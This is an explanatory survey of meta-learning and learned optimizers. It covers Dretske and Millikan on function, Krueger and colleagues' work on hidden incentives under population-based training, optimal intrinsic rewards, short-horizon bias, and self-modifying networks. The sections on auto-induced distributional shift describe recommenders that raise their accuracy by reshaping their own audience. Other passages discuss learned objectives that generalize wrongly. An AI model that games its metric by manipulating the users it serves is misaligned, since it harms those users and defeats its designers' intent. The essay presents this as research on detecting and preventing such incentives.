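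A moth with an inborn reflex to dive when it hears a bat also has a state that indicates something and causes a movement. But this moth got its wiring from its genes, and would have the same wiring if it had never met a bat. That such states indicated bats to its ancestors explains why moths with this wiring are common, but according to Dretske, it doesn't explain why this moth dives. Sober had made a closely related claim, that natural selection can't explain why an individual organism has the traits it has instead of different ones (summarised in Helgeson 2013, *What selection can and cannot explain*). Bence Nanay criticised this claim, and Helgeson replies that Nanay's argument misses Sober's point.

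If Dretske is right, it matters how the outer loop works. A program found by the search in *AutoML-Zero* got its form from its ancestors, like the moth. Meta-gradients repeatedly adjust one set of weights, which is more like training the rat. Evolution strategies fall in between, because they try out many altered copies and combine the results into one network. Software is also copied routinely, unlike animals, and it isn't clear whether a newly downloaded copy of VeLO, which has never trained anything, is the trained individual or a descendant.

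The in-context learner is a clearer case. Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights in their version of Harlow's experiment, so any link between a new image and a choice formed during the network's own experience. This resembles the rat's learning, although earlier training gave the network the ability to form such links.

### Replies from teleosemantics

Teleosemantics is the view that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on its history. Ruth Millikan, one of its main proponents, includes evolutionary history as well as individual learning. In her account, a mechanism's function is to do whatever its predecessors did that explains why it was reproduced. The moth's state can therefore represent a bat, and the moth's evolutionary history helps explain its dive. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* cites her as an opponent of individualism,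 the view that a complete causal explanation of behaviour needs only states fixed by the individual's internal physical condition.

Millikan's account also covers new situations. A chameleon's colouring mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, so even a pattern that no chameleon has produced before can have a function. By the same reasoning, VeLO's update to a new kind of network would have the function of helping to lower that network's final loss.

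Another reply is that learning from rewards is itself a kind of selection. *Learning and Selection Processes* gives a teleological account of what learned behaviour is supposed to do, including behaviour acquired by operant conditioning, the kind of learning in the rat example. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini also treat Skinner's theory of conditioning and Darwin's theory as variations on one theme, though they do so to attack both. If conditioning is selection among one animal's behaviours, Dretske can still distinguish it from selection among animals, but he would have to explain why only selection among behaviours gives an indicator a role in explaining what an individual does.

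The replies make it easier to say that a frozen optimizer has a function and can fail at it. But a heart has the function of pumping blood without pursuing anything. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, Millikan's account gives the optimizer a purpose but leaves open whether it also has a goal.

Even the purpose can be ambiguous. When a frog snaps at a fly, its brain state might represent a fly or just a small dark moving thing. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls this the indeterminacy problem and says the most common reply relies on Sober's distinction. The reply would be that selection was for catching food, and snapping at small dark things was a by-product. Artiga notes that Goode and Griffiths seriously challenged this reply. Both descriptions may be correct at different levels of detail, which is one reason to doubt it.

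When an outer loop trains an update rule, researchers can read the selection criterion in the code. But "lowers the loss" and "lowers the loss of small image classifiers within 2,000 steps" both describe what Celo2's meta-training favoured. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only outside the range of that training.

### Breaking down or heading somewhere else

A rule can fail outside its training range by breaking down or by working well towards the wrong result. Hubinger and colleagues worry mostly about the second, in which a system's capabilities generalize but its objective does not, as with the agent that searches for red things. They mention in a footnote that a system might also fail to generalize at all.

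VeLO's known failures look mainly like breakdowns. Its run with an 8-billion-parameter language model was unstable, even though the network received the training loss as an input and so had a signal that something was wrong. This counts against a general ability to pursue a low loss, but it isn't decisive, because an agent can want something and lack the skill to get it. For example, a chess player who loses on an unfamiliar, larger board may still be trying to win.

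The slow rise in loss when VeLO runs past its planned end is weaker evidence against it pursuing an objective than it seems, because an agent that cared only about the loss at the deadline would have no reason to keep it low afterwards. To distinguish such an agent from an update rule that breaks down past the deadline, one would have to test how VeLO responds to disturbances, like the added noise, before the deadline.

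A rule that competently pursued the wrong objective would look different. Small gradients might always accompany a low loss on the rule's training tasks. On new tasks, the rule might then reliably move networks into regions where the gradients are tiny but the loss is high. If it did this from many starting points, and moved the network back after someone pushed it away, the hypothesis that the rule pursues small gradients would predict its behaviour much better than the hypothesis that it pursues a low loss or that it has broken down.

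Steady progress towards the wrong result isn't enough to establish a goal. Gradient descent with its steps reversed raises the loss on task after task, and resumes the climb after a disturbance. These runs alone don't establish that it wants a high loss, because its formula is otherwise the same and it did nothing to adapt when its steps began to have the opposite effect. The imagined rule would need to adapt when its own updates were reversed. If it still reached the regions with small gradients, there would be good reason to say that it had an objective of its own.

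## What does an outer training loop do to the behaviour of the learner inside it?

Adding an outer loop can reverse a learner's behaviour even when the reward and the learner's own update rule stay the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, though they had systems such as news recommenders in mind. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can score higher by making better predictions or by changing its audience to be easier to predict.

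Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's name for a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such a change can be welcome, as when a driver brakes after a collision warning and avoids the predicted crash. It is a problem when nobody intended the system to improve its score by changing its own input data.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

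A recommender would be more accurate if it drove away unpredictable users, so there is an incentive to do so. A myopic learner, whose updates consider only the present step, cannot discover this, so the incentive stays hidden. A revealed incentive can also go unpursued because the task is too hard or the data too scarce. It is therefore hard to tell from a complicated system's good behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, so Krueger and colleagues built tests simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

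### A game against one's past self

In the main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and receives this reward:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step, whatever the last move was, but it lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −1/2 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates.

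Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so later rewards had no weight in the agent's updates. The agent's policy was a single number that determined its probability of defecting, and REINFORCE, a standard hand-designed rule, adjusted this number. The agents learned to defect, which is the desired result in this test because it shows that the learner ignores the future.

The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After every T inner steps, PBT ranked the learners only by their reward on the last step, overwrote the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly perturbed every learner's hyperparameters (here, the learning rate). The copies included the parameters, so PBT could spread a behaviour directly.

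Many agents now cooperated when populations were large and intervals were short, although the reward and the discount factor were unchanged. Short intervals give PBT more chances to copy, and large populations are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent with a high score.

A prediction task gave a similar result. At each step, the learner had to guess two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both average zero, so guessing 0 for each minimises the expected squared error on that step. However, a guess above 0.5 for y₂ made the next y₁ exactly 0 instead of random. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Repeatedly guessing just above 0.5 for y₂, while still guessing 0 for y₁, adds about 0.25 to the error on y₂ but removes the error of 1 on y₁, so the average falls to about 1.25. Learners trained with plain gradient descent kept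 guessing 0 for y₂, while those trained with PBT often moved towards the higher guess.

### Why the interval can be a single step

PBT brought out cooperation even when T was 1, so that it compared the agents after every step on that step's reward alone. The effect therefore doesn't require PBT to measure performance over a longer period than the inner loop does.

The averages show how this can happen. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability p, then

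average reward = p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

An agent that cooperates with probability p earns an average reward of p − p/2 − 1/2, or (p − 1)/2. The p comes from its previous move and the −p/2 from its present one. In the inner loop, REINFORCE updates a myopic agent after the previous move has already happened, so only the −p/2 matters and the update lowers p. The outer loop, population-based training (PBT), compares whole agents and favours those with a high p, because they probably cooperated on the previous step too and so have a higher average reward.

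Krueger and colleagues also work through the start of an example by hand, with five agents and no inner loop. All five have been cooperating when agent A switches to defecting. The first two rows below follow their account, and the later rows continue it using the same copying rule.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Agents C, D and E | PBT then copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | A over B |
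| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | cooperate, 0 | B over A |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over A |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over A |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | C over B |
| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | C over B |

From step 7 on, everyone cooperates again. Defection spread once, because it paid off before its cost arrived, and then died out.

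To separate the two possible causes, Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms that had only one of them. They replaced PBT with an outer loop that also used REINFORCE and adjusted the agent to raise its total reward over the last T steps. This outer loop produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. A longer horizon can therefore be enough to produce cooperation, but PBT's effect at T = 1 needs another explanation. This makes it harder to distinguish the two loops by their timescales.

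The other control, Q-learning, had no outer loop. It estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But during a run of cooperation, the agent mostly cooperates after having cooperated, which earns 0, and during a run of defection it mostly earns −1/2. These correlations can bring the two estimates together.

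In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning agents with γ set to zero ended up cooperating most of the time, with both value estimates near −0.07. Extending the runs to 50,000 steps did not correct this. The researchers had given these agents one artificial memory of a bad defection and fixed the starting state as "cooperated". Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The control shows that correlation alone can be enough to produce cooperation, but not that ordinary Q-learning often fails in this way.

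### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, context swapping, in which the learners rotate through copies of the environment. With N learners and N copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. The previous move in a learner's new environment is then another learner's move, and the average reward becomes

q − p/2 − 1/2

where q is how often the other learner cooperates. This falls as p rises, so an agent that cooperates gives up 1/2 and hands the benefit to a rival.

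Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level without PBT, and the Q-learning agents all defected. The main exception was PBT with ten agents and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With so few learners, each one soon returns to an environment it has already influenced.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, which is closer to the case that motivated the research. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article at the top of the page increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without PBT, using matched random seeds.

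Population-based training (PBT) raised accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users change faster and their interests drift faster and further. In most runs, with or without PBT, the audience collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, PBT was associated with less drift than ordinary training, perhaps because only a fairly accurate recommender can benefit from an audience that is easier to predict.

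Context swapping made no clear difference to the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think context swapping doesn't suit this task, because the copies soon have different audiences and a recommender that has adapted to one does badly with the next. The simulation had drift built into it, so it doesn't measure how much real recommenders change their users. It does show that a remedy that works when all the copies stay alike can fail once they diverge.

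### Whose incentive is it?

PBT led the agents to cooperate without making them far-sighted. Each agent in the game is a single probability, which can't hold a forecast or a goal. The inner loop isn't far-sighted either, because REINFORCE still pushes every agent towards defection. If PBT stopped, REINFORCE would presumably undo the cooperation. PBT ranks agents by one step's reward, and its program contains nothing about the future.

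The incentive is best attributed to the agent and PBT together. Neither the agent's update nor PBT's ranking includes the long-run benefit of cooperating, but the combination reliably produces agents that obtain it. Similarly, the thermostat in Kenton and colleagues' work adapts only in combination with its designers. Under the same pressure, a larger learner might come to make predictions about the future, and part of the incentive would then belong to the learner itself, but these experiments could not test that.

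An engineer who checked only the reward and the discount factor would find nothing wrong. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric specifies the ends, while the choice of training algorithm helps determine the means. Someone who adds population-based training (PBT) to save time on tuning therefore also changes the means the system will find.

### Rewarding a limited agent for something else

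PBT changed the agents' behaviour but not their reward. An outer loop can also change the reward, and there may be good reason to do so. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that an artificial agent with limited memory or foresight often does better by its designer's standard if it pursues a goal different from the designer's.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state this as the optimal reward problem:

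choose r to maximise the average of F(history of an agent that learns from r)

F is the designer's standard, called fitness by analogy with evolution, and r is the reward function the agent learns from. In the terms used for learned optimizers, F is the meta-objective and r is what the outer loop adjusts. The candidates for r include fitness itself, so the best candidate does at least as well as rewarding the agent for fitness directly.

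In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. One worm at a time is at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird sees the worm only when they are on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model assumes that everything relevant is visible at the present moment. It can't represent the fact that the bird has just checked a corridor and found it empty. Singh and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

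reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten) + b × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The second term is a bonus for doing something it hasn't done lately. They averaged the results over 200 simulated lifetimes.

| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
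| Best reward found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird with the fitness reward usually got stuck after about one worm, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. Random movement did much better. With the best reward, an action the bird had not taken for ten steps was worth 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for having eaten. The bird therefore kept revisiting the corridors and ate the worms it found there. Without the term for eating, it would have had no reason to eat a worm when it reached one.

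Sorg and colleagues tested the connection with the agent's limits more directly. They let the bird see the worm but varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Planning eight steps ahead was always enough to find a route, and no substitute reward then beat fitness. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever its reward was. At depths in between, the substitute reward helped, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. They conjecture that an agent without such limits never needs a reward different from the designer's.

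The best reward also depends on the environment. The bonus for variety helps when the worm always moves to another corridor, but if the worm kept reappearing in one place, the same bonus would often lead the bird away from it.

### Learned intrinsic rewards

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic when an activity is rewarding in itself. Harlow's monkeys, for example, worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without food. Singh and colleagues argue that such motives can arise from selection for fitness, and that they differ from hunger only in how directly the rewarded activity leads to fitness.

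Singh and colleagues' other experiment shows this with two boxes that can contain food. The agent has to open a box and eat at once, before the food escapes, and only eating counts towards fitness. They tried 54,000 reward functions. When the boxes always held food, the best reward function gave the hungry agent a positive reward just for having a box half open.

In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. No behaviour could raise fitness in that time, but the best reward function still favoured opening boxes, and the agent had learned to get from one to another by the time the food arrived. Some other reward functions led agents to open boxes even more, but those agents didn't take the time to eat.

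Testing thousands of reward functions quickly takes too much computation. If a small network calculates the reward, an outer loop can instead use meta-gradients to train that network to increase the agent's fitness, much as DiscoRL's outer loop trains its meta-network. Unlike DiscoRL, a learned intrinsic reward leaves the agent with an ordinary update rule and changes only the reward that the agent is trained to maximize.

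### Outer loops with too short a view

An outer loop can also worsen a learner's behaviour without changing its loss function. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that an outer loop selects learning rates that are much too small if it evaluates them after too few steps.

Two parameters are enough to see why. Let the loss be

L = θ₁²/2 + 0.01 × θ₂²/2

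so that it is steep in θ₁ and shallow in θ₂. Each step uses a random sample of data, which adds noise with a variance of 1 to the gradient for θ₁. Suppose θ₁² is 1 on average and θ₂ is 10, so each term contributes 0.5 to the loss. A step with a learning rate of 1 leaves an average loss of 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99, because the noise keeps θ₁ jumping about. A rate of 0.5 damps the noise and leaves 0.25 + 0.495 = 0.745.

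An outer loop that optimizes one step at a time would therefore set the rate to about 0.5, then about a third, then about a quarter. After 200 such steps, θ₂ would still be above 9 and the loss about 0.44. If the rate instead stayed at 1 for 180 steps and fell only in the last 20, the loss would be higher for most of the run, but θ₂ would end at about 1.6 and the loss at about 0.04.

Wu and colleagues analysed a version with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps. Choosing the best learning rate and momentum for each single step gave a final loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed settings. A schedule chosen to minimise the final loss reached 4.25.

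The same bias appeared when training a small network to recognise digits. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times higher with a schedule chosen for its results after 100 steps than with one chosen for its results after 20,000. The difference in classification errors was smaller.

The bias arises only with both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions. Without noise, choosing the best rate for each step is also best in the long run on a loss of this kind, so the earlier example with L = θ²/2 could safely learn its rate from one step at a time. But removing the noise from the outer loop's trial steps did not fix the bias. When Wu and colleagues used the same batch of data for all of those steps, the chosen rates became so large that training was unstable.

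Current methods address only part of the problem. Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 with persistent evolution strategies, as *Celo* (2025) did for its predecessor. This method accounts for effects beyond a single 50-step segment but not beyond the end of a meta-training run, and real training runs are often far longer.

Huang and colleagues describe two ways to choose run lengths. The outer loop can draw them at random from a wide range, or start with short runs and lengthen them as meta-training proceeds. Celo2 also avoids the most direct form of the bias, because the user sets the overall step size and the learned network can't shrink it.

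### When ordinary training changes later learning

A learner can change how it learns even without an outer loop. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up aliases for famous people.

The training data contained definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and separate questions with answers, such as a question about what xyz did, answered "queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and definitions with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify abc as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the UK.

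In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but without any questions. When they then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the difference must have come from the earlier fine-tuning. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions.

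Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The training program had no meta-objective, and the second stage's loss covered only the definitions, so it did not reward treating the tags differently. The update formula also stayed the same, but a gradient depends on the parameters at which it is computed, so the first stage could change the effect of later updates.

Their main hypothesis concerns the directions of the gradients. If the model takes a small gradient step on a definition, its loss on a related question changes by roughly

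−α × (gradient for the definition · gradient for the question)

where the dot stands for the dot product. The better the two gradients align, the more the definition helps with the question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this for the new aliases before the model had trained on them, and found better alignment for definitions with the reliable tag.

Small batches are known to favour parameters at which the gradients of different examples align. The effect did weaken as the batches grew, and practically disappeared when each step used all the data. But the model also learned less overall in those runs, so they don't establish the cause.

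When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one, so it had not simply learned to believe one tag and doubt the other. They could not explain why. The effect also depended on word order and appeared only when the person's name came last. A small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles and an image network showed the effect too, so it doesn't require pretraining on text. All of these datasets were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs with the data real language models learn from.

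## Can differences in speed tell one optimizer from another?

Outer loops usually change more slowly than the systems they train. Celo2's outer loop changed the update rule once every 50 steps of the learner, and the bandit-playing network's weights stayed fixed while its hidden state changed with every pull. One could therefore try to draw the line by speed, without considering goals, and call whatever changes slowly the base optimizer and whatever changes fast the learned system.

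### Fast and slow updates

Mathematicians have studied coupled processes that run at different speeds, starting from a practical problem. An outer algorithm may need to solve a smaller problem at each step, and an inner algorithm may need many small steps to solve it. As *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains, the traditional method runs the inner algorithm almost to convergence before every outer step. Two-timescale stochastic approximation runs both at once, with larger steps for the inner one.

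Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the main result, which dates from 1997. There are two updates, each of which depends on both variables:

new x = x + a × (h(x, y) + noise)

new y = y + b × (g(x, y) + noise)

Both variables change at every step n, and h and g give the average direction of each change. The step sizes a and b shrink as n grows, slowly enough that the variables can still travel any distance, but fast enough that the noise averages out. The slow variable's step size b must also shrink faster than a, so that b/a goes to zero. With a = 1/n^0.6 and b = 1/n, for example, the ratio is 0.063 at step 1,000 and 0.004 at step 1,000,000.

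Once the ratio is small, y hardly moves while x runs, so one can analyse x as if y were constant. If x always settles at a single point λ(y), one can then analyse y as if x were already there. Borkar calls the slow variable "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast variable "quasi-equilibrated" relative to the slow one. If y also has a single resting point y*, the pair converges to (λ(y*), y*) with probability one. The result assumes that both variables stay bounded, which usually needs a separate proof.

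A learner with one parameter θ can illustrate this. Its loss is (θ − φ)²/2, so training moves θ towards φ, a number that the outer loop controls. The meta-objective is (θ − 3)²/2, which is lowest when θ is 3. Without noise, and with fixed step sizes for simplicity, the updates are

new θ = θ + 0.5 × (φ − θ)

new φ = φ + b × (3 − θ)

The outer update is a shortcut that follows the true meta-gradient only if θ has already caught up with φ. Suppose θ starts at 0 and φ at 1. If b is 0.01, θ is 1.17 and φ is 1.21 after ten steps, and they are 2.28 and 2.29 after 100. Assuming that θ equals φ throughout gives 2.27, so the shortcut causes little error. If b is 0.5, the outer loop keeps raising φ while θ lags behind, and φ reaches 4.69 before it turns back and eventually settles. If b is 2, φ is at 12 after two steps and at −11.6 after five, and the swings keep growing.

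A difference in speed can make it possible to study two loops separately. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a more precise version of the claim that the fast process tracks a settled point set by the slow variable. For any distance, there is a single waiting time after which the idealised fast process is within that distance of its settled point, and the same waiting time works for every value of the slow variable in a bounded region.

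The outer loops of learned optimizers often don't meet these conditions. Fifty steps into a run, a learner trained with Celo2 is still far from settled. Its state depends on more than the current meta-parameters, so Celo2's outer loop has to keep a running sum of its earlier nudges. DiscoRL's outer loop traces the effect of the meta-network through 20 agent updates instead of assuming that the agent has finished learning.

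Neural networks add a further difficulty, because their losses usually have many resting points. The fast process may settle at different ones or never settle, and the slow process moves in a different direction in each case. Borkar shows how to describe the set of possible directions, but says that finding a principle for choosing among them is still a challenge.

### Ranking the parts of a model by frequency

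In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) use speed to describe nearly everything in deep learning. They define a component's update frequency as the number of times it changes per unit of time, where one unit is one update step over one data point. Component A ranks as faster than component B if A changes more often, or if they change equally often but computing B's state at a given moment requires A's state at that moment. This ranking sorts the components into levels, and each level contains one or more optimization problems, each with its own parameters, objective and data stream.

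Speed in Borkar's theory is how far each variable moves in a step, whereas this ranking is based on how often it moves. Borkar's two variables change equally often, and each update uses the other variable's previous value, so they would be on the same level by the definitions in *Nested Learning*.

Momentum is the paper's first example of a hidden level. Gradient descent on the loss (m − g)²/2, with a learning rate of 1 − β, produces the running average m of the gradients g, where β is again the weight on the old average. Suppose β is 0.9, m is 0.5 and g is −2. The slope of that loss is m − g = 2.5, so the step takes m to 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. The usual averaging formula also gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.25. Training with momentum therefore contains two gradient descents, one that fits m to the gradients and one that uses m to change the weights. Behrouz and colleagues call momentum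 a memory that compresses past gradients. They argue that Adam is one too, and that it is the best possible memory of its kind for a particular squared-error objective.

Momentum and the weights both change once per step, so frequency alone can't separate them. The tie-break ranks momentum as faster because computing the new weights requires the new momentum. In ordinary training, part of the optimizer is therefore faster than the learner, the reverse of what the proposal predicts.

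The algebra is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because any update that adds a quantity c to a number m is a gradient step on the loss −c × m, whose slope is −c. For example, a counter that goes up by one each time does gradient descent on −m. We therefore learn about as little from writing a process as gradient descent on some loss as we do from finding a score that Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap perfectly maximises.

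Transformers provide the two extremes of the ranking. Besides attention layers, they contain feedforward layers, which process each token separately and store much of what the model learned in pretraining. The feedforward weights don't change once training is over, so their frequency is 0. Attention gets a frequency of infinity. An attention layer returns a weighted average of values, and a weighted average is also the number with the lowest weighted squared error. For the values 2 and 4 with weights 0.25 and 0.75, the error

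0.25 × (2 − M)² + 0.75 × (4 − M)²

is lowest at M = 3.5, which is the average. The layer computes this answer directly from the whole context, so there is no series of updates to count.

Behrouz and colleagues conclude from examples like these that architectures and optimizers are the same kind of thing at different levels, one compressing tokens and the other gradients. In their view, pretraining is in-context learning with the entire training set as context, and learned optimizers and ordinary ones like Adam are instances of a single concept that differ in update frequency and data. They also see no clear boundary between training a model and using it.

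### What HOPE tests

Those conclusions are redescriptions that follow from ways of writing the equations, so an experiment could hardly refute them. Behrouz and colleagues also built a model called HOPE, and experiments could refute claims about its performance.

HOPE has two main parts. In the first, small networks produce the keys, values, learning rates and forgetting rates that the model uses to store what it reads. These networks change during reading, and each generates the target values for its own updates. The second part is a chain of feedforward blocks with different update periods. A block with a period of C tokens adds up its changes over those tokens and applies them together. If a fast block loses some information in an update, a slower block may still have it.

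With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, HOPE averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests. Titans, an earlier model that also updates a memory while reading, averaged 56.8%, and a transformer averaged 53.4%. The transformer was better at recalling details from its input and won all six short recall tests, in one case by 67.3% to 41.9%. When the models had to find one of several similar items in a text of 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4% and HOPE scored 14.8%.

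Other experiments come closer to testing the update frequencies. In one, Behrouz and colleagues gave models material on two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, then asked for translations into English. A model using ordinary in-context learning did far worse than when it had learned each language separately. Adding levels with different update periods reduced this drop in performance, and with three extra levels the model nearly matched the ordinary model's scores on the separate languages.

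They also removed or changed parts of HOPE one at a time. Removing the chain of blocks lowered average accuracy on the reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%. Moving the network that produces the values to the slowest level, so that it no longer changed during reading, lowered accuracy more, to 55.1%. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

The results are decent evidence that some models benefit from parts that change at different rates. They don't support the broader claim about architectures and optimizers, because HOPE's scores would be the same whether or not momentum is described as a memory.

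### Loops that run at the same pace

In some systems, the outer loop is no slower than the inner one. When Baydin and colleagues tune a learning rate online, the rate changes after every step of the learner. In the worked example at the beginning, the rate's first change was larger than the learner's. The outer step size and the formula for the meta-gradient stayed fixed. Population-based training with an interval of one step is similar, and its rule for ranking and copying is also fixed.

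Learned optimizers can also train one another. Metz, Freeman and colleagues did this in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), a year before VeLO. They started with a population of randomly initialized optimizers and used those optimizers to update their own weights, without Adam or any other hand-designed update rule. Progress was slow at first but sped up as the optimizers got better at training one another. The optimizers doing the training and those being trained were the same kind of network, and neither was slower than the other. People still designed the meta-objective and the form of population-based training that selected among the optimizers.

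### Weight matrices that modify themselves

In 1993 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed putting all of a network's weights under the network's own control. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) describes his original design as a recurrent network with special inputs and outputs for reading and changing its weights. Each weight had a binary address, like a location in a computer's memory.

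Their own version developed from a design in which a slow network, fixed after training, keeps rewriting the weights of a fast one. One can add a third network to rewrite the slow network, but then the third is fixed, and so on upwards. Irie and colleagues instead put everything into one matrix W. Multiplying the input by W gives an output, a key, a query and a learning rate β. Multiplying the key by W gives the value that the matrix currently stores for that key, and multiplying the query by W gives a replacement. The update is then

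new W = W + σ(β) × (replacement − stored value) ⊗ key

where σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the other, so two short lists can change the whole matrix at once. Suppose that the key picks out a single column of W. If an entry in that column is 2, the replacement is 5 and σ(β) is 0.5, the entry becomes 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The numbers that produce keys, queries and learning rates are in W too, so each update can affect how the next one works.

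The self-modifying matrix did about as well as the two-network design at classifying images from a few examples. In another test, where the images switched partway through from handwritten characters to photographs, the matrix classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly and the two-network design 50.4%. On new levels of six video games, the matrix had a normalised score of 20.0 and the two-network design 18.6, with spreads of nearly 2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. A version of the matrix that couldn't modify itself scored 15.3. The ability to change during use clearly helped, but having a separate slow network made little difference. The matrix could also set its own learning rates, but they varied little, staying between 0.50 and 0.65 in the games.

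While the matrix runs, every entry can change at every step, so there is no slow part to call the optimizer. But the update formula, which people wrote, stays fixed. So does the starting value of W, which ordinary gradient descent found beforehand and which the matrix returns to at the start of each new task. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix and says that this starting value encodes the "seed self-modification algorithm".

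Irie and colleagues cite "Risks from Learned Optimization" for the warning that, in longer runs, nothing guarantees that the matrix's changes to itself will preserve the training objective. Gradient descent on that objective ended before the matrix began to run, and the fixed formula then limits the form of each change but not its purpose.

### Removing the outer loop

In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to remove the need for the gradient descent that finds the starting weights. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, begins with a randomly initialized network that can change all its own weights. The network runs for a while, changes itself and goes into a pool with its earlier versions. The program then picks a version to run next, choosing those with a higher average reward more often.

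The first test was a two-armed bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. After about 40 rounds of modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the rewarded arm. Simple hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing, even though Kirsch and Schmidhuber had tuned the size of hill climbing's noise. They take this as a sign that the method selected for useful ways of changing as well as for good behaviour. In a third test, the rewarded arm switched at random intervals, and the networks adapted only if they received the reward as an input.

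Kirsch and Schmidhuber call these experiments minimalistic, and the tasks are very small. But the experiments show that a learning procedure can improve without a hand-written rule for adjusting its weights from the results. They still use a fixed selection rule and a formula by which the networks change themselves. Kirsch and Schmidhuber say it is an open question whether the selection rule is itself a small meta-optimizer, because an optimizer normally determines how solutions change, and here the networks do that themselves. The selection rule plausibly still counts as an outer loop, since without it nothing would favour good changes over bad ones.

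An argument in the same paper poses a problem for any criterion based on speed. A large enough network with fixed weights can exactly imitate a self-modifying network that has none, by storing that network's weights in its memory and computing each change there. The fixed weights then work like an interpreter running another program. They are the slowest part of the system, but calling them the base optimizer would be odd, because what the system learns and how it learns are both in the memory.

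### What the ordering leaves out

Differences in speed are still useful for deciding how to test an update rule. If the rule hardly changes during a learner's run, experiments with a frozen copy should predict fairly well what happens while the outer loop is active. If the rule and the learner change at a similar pace, as in online tuning, a frozen copy may behave quite differently from the combined system.

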